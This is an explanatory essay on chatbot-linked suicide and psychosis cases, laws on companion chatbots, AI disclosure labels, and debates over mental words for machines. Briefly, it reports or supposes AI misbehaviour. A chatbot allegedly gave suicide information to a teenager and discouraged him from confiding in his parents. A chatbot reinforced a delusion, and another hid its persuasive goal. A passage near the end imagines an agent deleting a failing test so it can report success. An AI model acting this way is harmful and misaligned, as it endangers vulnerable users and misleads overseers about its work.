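The most serious reports concern people who died by suicide or lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

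In a California State Senate press release, legislators promoting a law said that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT". This is their account, not a court's finding. In an earlier case, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI after his death in 2024. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused his death.

Saved conversations can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote. If the passages quoted in a complaint are accurate and in context, a reader can judge that a reply was dangerous without knowing whether it changed the outcome. It is much harder to know whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, since many people who confide suicidal thoughts to it were already in danger.

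Clinical reports include more of a patient's history. In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. That would fit the tendency of models trained for warmth to agree with false beliefs.

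Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Staff don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number may be higher. But a note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT doesn't show whether the delusion began before the chatbot use.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Any service that large will have many users in crisis, since about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. The figures therefore show how many people a bad reply could reach, but not how many people chatbots have made ill.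 Estimating that would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use them.

### Rules for artificial companions

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that it isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, a duty that the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says begins on July 1, 2027.

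The word "knows" leaves a large gap, because an operator that never asks a user's age may not know it. California has since passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, signed by the governor on September 10, 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The law also sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An alert could save a life, but a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else.

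Adam's Law was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. Most Californian laws take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they are urgent or set their own date (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed an earlier version of the bill as not urgent (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). These services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotions. The law firm Latham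 & Watkins reports that providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. China therefore regulates users' emotional relationship with the AI as well as what they know about it.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious.

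### Whether "this is an AI" works

A notice that a chatbot is an AI can help someone who thinks a person is typing. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. Users of a companion app usually know it is an AI, so they learn little from a reminder.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent AI label just before Article 50 became applicable. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with one. The label didn't make people feel noticeably colder toward the chatbot. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without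 a label, already knew they were talking to an AI.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative.

The experiment tested persuasion in one short conversation, so it doesn't show whether a reminder after three hours would weaken an attachment or get a teenager to take a break. The most effective part of a Californian reminder may be the suggestion to stop, which at least interrupts the conversation. The British adults who were sad to lose Llama had agreed to take part in a study of AI, so they became attached even though they knew what it was.

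If information about a program's purpose works better than information about its nature, a companion app might have to disclose that its maker earns more when people stay longer. This experiment did not test such a notice. Regulators could also limit the behaviour that pressures people to stay. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends that users be able to delete a companion's memories. It also recommends that the program let conversations end naturally, without expressing jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves.

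## Mental vocabulary in programming and research

Programmers know that the software they write isn't aware of them, but they routinely talk about it in mental terms. They say that the server thinks the user has logged out, or that the printer doesn't know about the new paper size. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, considered this habit a cause of bad software and campaigned against it for more than a decade. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he suggested that university departments fine people for it: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty. He expected one semester's fines to pay for two scholarships.

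### Dijkstra's argument

Dijkstra explained his objection in *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk he gave to philosophers in Texas. He began by describing a film of amoebae that he had watched with about a hundred other scientists in the Netherlands. For a long time they saw only grey blots drifting. Then one amoeba began to divide, its halves pulling in opposite directions, and when the thread between them broke, the audience sighed with relief. Like Heider and Simmel's students, the scientists had seen individuals who wanted something.

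He argued that such thinking explains nothing. In his account, which he admitted was simplified, people in antiquity thought a stone fell because it wanted to be at the centre of the earth, and that a heavier stone was more eager to get there. When Galileo found that heavier stones fall no faster, a defender of the theory could answer that they were also lazier, so the theory could fit any result and predicted nothing.

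He also thought it did harm. Any likeness between a person and a thing is small beside the differences, and someone who describes the thing in human words can't control which human associations come with them. He once left a conference lecture after hearing a single sentence that began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy". The guys were two components of a computer network. His argument about what such sentences do to programmers has four steps:

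1. Human words for a component invite the programmer to identify with it and imagine being it while it runs.
2. People experience themselves as existing in time, so the programmer imagines what happens first, what happens next and so on. Dijkstra called this operational reasoning.
3. A program can run in many different ways, and the number of cases to consider grows explosively.
4. Nobody can go through them all, so designs that people produce in this way are full of errors.

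Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about the text of a program as mathematicians reason about a formula, without imagining it running.

### A loop checked in two ways

A short program shows the difference. It finds the highest temperature in a list:

```
warmest = t[1]
for k = 2 to n
    if t[k] > warmest then warmest = t[k]
```

Here t[1] is the first temperature, t[k] is the one at position k, and n is the number of temperatures. A programmer who reasons operationally picks a list, such as 3, 7 and 5 degrees, and follows one run:

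| Stage | Temperature examined | What happens | Value of "warmest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | The program copies it | 3 |
| k = 2 | 7 | 7 is higher than 3, so it replaces 3 | 7 |
| k = 3 | 5 | 5 is not higher than 7, so nothing changes | 7 |

The answer is right, but the programmer has checked only one list. On each pass, the new temperature either replaces the old value or doesn't, so three temperatures allow four paths through the program. A month of 31 temperatures allows 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. The programmer can trace a few dozen of them and hope the others work.

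The alternative is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. In this loop, the invariant is that "warmest" is the highest temperature examined so far. It is true at the start, because the highest of one temperature is that temperature. If it is true before a pass, it is also true afterwards. When the next temperature is higher than "warmest", it is higher than everything before it, and the program stores it. When it isn't higher, the old value is still the highest, and the program keeps it. At the end the program has examined the whole list, so "warmest" is the highest temperature in the list. This argument covers more than a billion paths by considering two cases, and it works for a list of any length. (In a fully formal proof, the programmer attaches the invariant to a place in the text and applies a rule for loops, so that even "before" and "afterwards" disappear.)

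Checking an invariant can also reveal an error that traces do not show. Suppose the first line were "warmest = 0" and the loop began with the first temperature. The program would still give 7 for the list above, and it would give the correct answer for every list with a temperature above zero. But the invariant is false at the start, because 0 is not a temperature from the list. For a week when every temperature was below zero, the program would give a high of 0 degrees.

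In 1988 Dijkstra made the same point with a puzzle now called the mutilated chessboard. Someone cuts two opposite corner squares off an eight-by-eight board, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them? Trying every arrangement would take an enormous amount of work, and it is much quicker to colour the squares black and white, as on a chessboard. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cover 31 black and 31 white squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the mutilated board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. The same argument works for every rectangle with sides of even length, whereas someone who had tried every arrangement on one board would have to start again on the next.

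Both examples show that checking cases one at a time is wasteful, but not that words such as "want" make programmers do it. Dijkstra's evidence for that psychological claim was mostly anecdotal. For instance, he reported that an international group of computer scientists had wasted several years on a distinction between the "obligations" of a component's environment and the component's "responsibilities".

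A similar distinction has since proved useful in "design by contract", which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s. The programmer writes down what a routine's caller must guarantee and what the routine must then deliver. Although the contract is a human metaphor, it leads programmers away from operational reasoning and toward conditions that must always hold, which is close to what Dijkstra wanted.

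### Beginners who expect the computer to understand

The evidence that mental assumptions cause programming errors is better for beginners. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described persistent misunderstandings among students from primary school to college, whatever programming language they used. Thomas (2012), in *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, retells one of his examples. Slightly adapted, the program is:

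```
if size = 10 then print "Hello"
for size = 1 to 10
    print size
```

The computer runs these lines in order. It prints nothing at the first line unless "size" is already 10, then prints the numbers from 1 to 10 without returning to the first line. But 8 of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming predicted that "Hello" would appear after the 10. Pea called this a parallelism bug because the students assumed that several lines could be active at once.

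In an intentionality bug, the student assumes that the program has goals or can see what will happen elsewhere in its own text. In an egocentrism bug, the student assumes that the code contains more of their meaning than it does. For example, a student might write code to add up marks without first setting the total to zero, because a person would start from zero without being told. This is another case of the communicative discrepancy, since the computer receives only the text of the program, not the intentions behind it.

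Pea suggested that all these errors come from a "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can interpret what the student wrote. This fits the missing zero well, but "Hello" has a simpler explanation. In ordinary English, "If the phone rings, answer it" is a standing instruction. Spreadsheet formulas work the same way. A cell that displays "Hello" when another cell equals 10 will update whenever the other cell changes. A student who expects this from the program has learned the wrong rule for "if", but need not have imagined a mind. Researchers could test this by replacing "if" with an unfamiliar symbol and checking whether the error persists.

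Tracing a program by hand can help students lose such assumptions, because they have to do only what each line specifies. Dijkstra, however, didn't want students to trace programs. He proposed a first programming course in a language that no computer on campus could run, so that students would have to prove their programs correct instead of testing them. He wrote that hundreds of first-year students had successfully taken such a course every year since the early 1980s, but he didn't compare them with students taught in the usual way.

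Lister (2020) reviews research on how novices understand code and concludes that they must master tracing before they begin to reason about code abstractly. He thinks traditional teaching has failed mainly because it assumes students begin at the abstract stage. If he is right, students may need to learn operational reasoning before they can give it up. Students taught by Dijkstra's method might develop in a different order, though, which a comparison of the two courses could test.

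### Naming a routine "UNDERSTAND"

Researchers in artificial intelligence can also mistakenly believe that their programs have mental abilities because they want them to. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that reminds the programmer what a part is for.

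In the best-known passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from a paper by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, McDermott criticizes a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Until proven innocent, he writes, this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding.

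ELIZA would fail this test. If Weizenbaum had named its keyword-matching procedure "UNDERSTAND", someone reading the code might have thought it understood sentences at least a little. With a name like "G0034", the reader could judge it only by what it does.

Meaningless names cause problems too, since the next person to repair the program has to work out what G0034 is for. A name such as "FIND_KEYWORD" avoids both problems because it describes the operation without claiming a mental ability. Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint to the names of tests. A model that does well on the General Language Understanding Evaluation has done well on a particular set of tasks, whatever the test is called.

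McDermott, himself an AI researcher, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* to protect the field's credibility from sloppy thinking, according to Paine (2009). He conceded at the end that most of his colleagues were responsible people who produced good work. His complaint also doesn't depend on Dijkstra's psychology. A researcher could rigorously prove that a routine called "UNDERSTAND" meets its specification and still be wrong to think that it understands anything.

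### When it helps to say that a machine believes something

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that mental words could describe machines accurately. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it.

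McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat, which he said could believe that the room was too cold, too warm or all right. Nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he later compared leaving out such easy cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count fewer than two things. He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a machine could have beliefs without love, humour or a sense of beauty.

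McCarthy accepted that someone with the complete text of a program could in principle work out its behaviour by simulating it. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and people often can't observe the program's state. A description in terms of beliefs can also be close to what the designer had in mind, which makes errors easier to find. Suppose a phone's alarm rings an hour early after a flight from Paris to London. Someone who says that the phone still believes it is in Paris has already narrowed the search to where the phone stores its time zone and why this didn't change.

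Six years before Dijkstra's talk in Texas, McCarthy published another reason for ascribing beliefs to programs. He wrote that it may make it possible to derive general statements about a program that no finite number of simulations could provide. Dijkstra rejected tracing because it can't establish such statements, but he thought that mental language kept people tracing. The temperature program suggests that it needn't, since a programmer who says "it remembers the warmest day so far" has stated the invariant without imagining any particular run.

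However, the same sentence sounds just as true of the faulty version that starts from 0. A person who hadn't yet seen any temperatures would know that, but the program compares the first temperature with 0 as if 0 were a reading. So Dijkstra was right that human words can bring in associations the programmer never chose, even when those words don't lead to operational reasoning.

A precise definition can remove those associations from a mental word. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave one for "know" in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A computer in a network knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that would leave that computer in its present state. Suppose computer A sends B a message over an unreliable connection. A doesn't know that the message arrived, because A would be in the same state if it had been lost. If B sends an acknowledgement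 and A receives it, A knows that the message arrived, but B doesn't know that A knows. If A then acknowledges B's acknowledgement, A doesn't know whether this latest message arrived. Halpern and Moses used such definitions to prove, for all possible runs at once, that no number of messages over an unreliable connection can produce common knowledge, in which each computer knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

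McCarthy acknowledged that someone who knows a machine's beliefs and goals can predict only some of what it will do. A programmer can ignore the transistors because the rules of the programming language fully determine a program's result, but beliefs and goals don't form such a complete system.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose views McCarthy described as similar to his own, called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move from its electronics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). But it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what it ought to do.

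Dennett recounted a chess programmer's criticism of a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful and accurate, although no line of the program contained such a rule. McDermott's researcher has the reverse case, a label in the code for an ability the program lacks. An opponent can test the remark about the queen by playing a few games, but calling a loop "UNDERSTAND" gives no prediction to test.

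The intentional stance can also fail. When the copier repeated an instruction, Suchman's users assumed it wanted them to do something again, which led them to make more mistakes. The stance works only as far as its predictions come true, and people are likely to make mistakes when they apply it to a system whose failures they haven't yet seen.

### Whether experts are misled

Wheeler (2013), in *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*, points out that programmers who know that computers follow rules mindlessly still describe them in mental terms. He quotes the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, as saying that programmers don't feel empathy with their programs or believe that the programs are alive.

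Wheeler's explanation is that human languages developed for talking about people. "The program got confused" is much shorter than "the program executed a different path than the one expected by the program's programmer", and it does no harm if the listener understands it. But the short version leaves out what went wrong. A colleague who has to fix the program would learn more from "it read the month as the day", which is also short and uses no mental term except "read".

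The Jargon File suggests that a programmer who says "it got confused" instead of "I got confused" gains enough distance to think calmly about the error. Dijkstra thought such language helped programmers avoid blame. He wanted them to call a bug an error, because "bug" suggests something crept into the program while the programmer wasn't looking. In *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle* (1982), Dijkstra blamed the mathematician John von Neumann for bringing human terms into computing, and called this one of von Neumann's worst services to mankind.

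Dijkstra also gave an example that supports the other side. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he described the trees in a garden as "restless" on a windy day, then remarked that he hadn't intended the word. It didn't give him any false ideas about trees. But trees in the wind are familiar, and he thought metaphors were dangerous mainly when people met something radically new.

Experts' reports that they aren't misled are reasonable evidence about their considered beliefs, but weaker evidence about their work, because programmers don't notice the cases they overlook. An experiment could determine whether mental vocabulary affects their work. Researchers would give experienced programmers the same unfamiliar programs with hidden errors, and randomly assign them descriptions in either mental or neutral words, matched for length and detail. They would then count the errors each group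 found and record whether people traced runs or looked for invariants.

If Dijkstra was right, the programmers with mental descriptions should trace more runs and miss more errors, especially in programs with several components running at once, where the number of cases grows fastest. If McCarthy was right, they should find some errors faster, particularly when a component has out-of-date information. If Wheeler was right, the wording should make little difference to experts. It might still matter to beginners, so the experiment should test experts and beginners separately. If the programmers with mental descriptions traced more runs but missed no more errors, that would support Dijkstra's claim about how programmers think but not his warning about the consequences.

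There is stronger evidence for Dijkstra's claim that proof produces more reliable software than testing does. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, by giving them millions of random programs. They found more than 325 errors in all, but no wrong translations in the proved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of it correct. This result doesn't show that CompCert's developers avoided saying that it "knows" something.

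### "Hallucinate", "think" and "want"

A programmer who distrusts a mental word can usually read the code to find out what it stands for. This is much harder with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. McCarthy thought mental terms were most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely. But a misleading association is also harder to notice when nobody can easily check it against the code.

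The word "hallucinate" wrongly suggests that a language model occasionally enters a special state. The same process produces both its true references and its references to nonexistent books. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a model that produces a false reference hasn't misperceived a book.

Researchers can use the word "hallucination" without implying that a model perceives anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements and attributes them partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose an average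 of 0.8 points. But most people who see the word in a newspaper don't know this definition, and "false statement" or "invented reference" would make it clearer what to check.

"Think" is a harder case because there are serious arguments on both sides. Several companies use "thinking" for the text that a model produces before its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that this label leads users to trust answers because the text before them looks like careful reasoning, and leads researchers to study that text as if it showed how the model reached its answer. In related experiments, members of the group trained small models to find routes through mazes. The models did about as well when the intermediate steps in their training examples came from unrelated mazes. So the steps can help a model even when they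 don't mean what they appear to mean.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) think the common argument that a system trained on a simple objective can only have memorised patterns misunderstands optimisation, the process of adjusting a system until it does well by some measure. A simple measure can produce complicated abilities. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever reproduces successfully, and it has produced animals that plan. They also describe failures that show differences between human and machine cognition, so they don't conclude that models think as people do.

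*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, has evidence for both sides. They gave a Claude model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model had produced any of the second line, which ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". "It planned the rhyme" is legitimate by McCarthy's standard because it expresses the same information about the model as it would about a poet, that the ending was present before the rest of the line and influenced it.

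When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It would therefore be false to say that the model explained how it did the sum. Each mental word needs to be checked separately, because "plan" can fit a model even when "explain" doesn't.

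Bender (2026) objects to the term "artificial intelligence." She argues that programs for folding proteins, playing chess, translating and producing text are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that grouping them under one term is part of a marketing pitch and creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. This is a fair warning against taking a success in protein research as evidence about a chatbot. It applies less well to translating and producing text, because a single language model can both translate and answer questions on almost any subject.

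The word "want" can help people predict what agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, will do. Someone who wants to finish a report will look for another computer if theirs breaks down. If an agent likewise tries other methods when one fails, saying that it "wants to finish the task" conveys this persistence. A developer who describes the agent this way may also think to ask whether it would delete a failing test in order to report success. But a person who wants something may also be disappointed not to get it, and may still want it tomorrow. The agent's persistence is not evidence of disappointment, and whether a model can feel anything is a separate dispute. A developer can make the same prediction without implying disappointment or a lasting desire by writing that the agent "keeps trying other methods until the tests pass".

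### Describing people as machines

Dijkstra thought the habit of describing machines as people went along with a habit of describing people as machines. He complained that articles on computer-assisted learning reduced education to building up conditioned reflexes. He wrote that they treated Pavlov's dog as the essence of mankind, when it captured only a tiny fraction of what it is to be a dog.

According to *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026), Waters introduced the psychological term "mechanomorphism" in 1948 for interpreting human behaviour through the concepts of machines. Capraro's own term, LLMorphism, is narrower and means the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model.

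Capraro proposes two ways in which the belief might spread. The first is by analogy, when people notice that models write like humans and infer that humans think like models. The second is through vocabulary. Earlier generations described the mind in terms of hydraulics, clockwork and computers, and people can now describe themselves in terms of "prompting", "training data" and "next-token prediction". The inference from output to process is invalid because, as with the sum above, a schoolchild and Claude can both answer 95 to 36 plus 59 using different methods.

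Some comparisons are reasonable, because people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. McCarthy even hoped researchers could develop theories of belief and wanting in the simpler setting of machines and later apply them to humans. Capraro objects when people turn a partial similarity into a general account of thought that leaves out the body, emotions, personal history and responsibility to others.

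Capraro suggests that comparing people to programs could have several consequences. Employers who see staff as producers of text may find it natural to replace them with a program that produces similar text. Teachers may accept a fluent answer as proof that a student has understood. Doctors may pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look, and so underestimate how ill an articulate patient is. People who regard an action as the output of earlier inputs may also stop asking why someone did it. Capraro expects more resistance from nurses, therapists and teachers of young children, who constantly see in their work what the comparison leaves out.

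Capraro presents these consequences as hypotheses and writes that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. Some of the consequences also have other explanations. Employers, for example, replaced people with machines long before language models, usually to save money. The belief will also be hard to measure, because someone who says "I hallucinated that meeting" may mean it no more literally than someone who says the printer hates them. A questionnaire would have to ask which differences between people and language models respondents accept, and researchers would then have to test whether the answers predict how respondents treat patients, students or employees.
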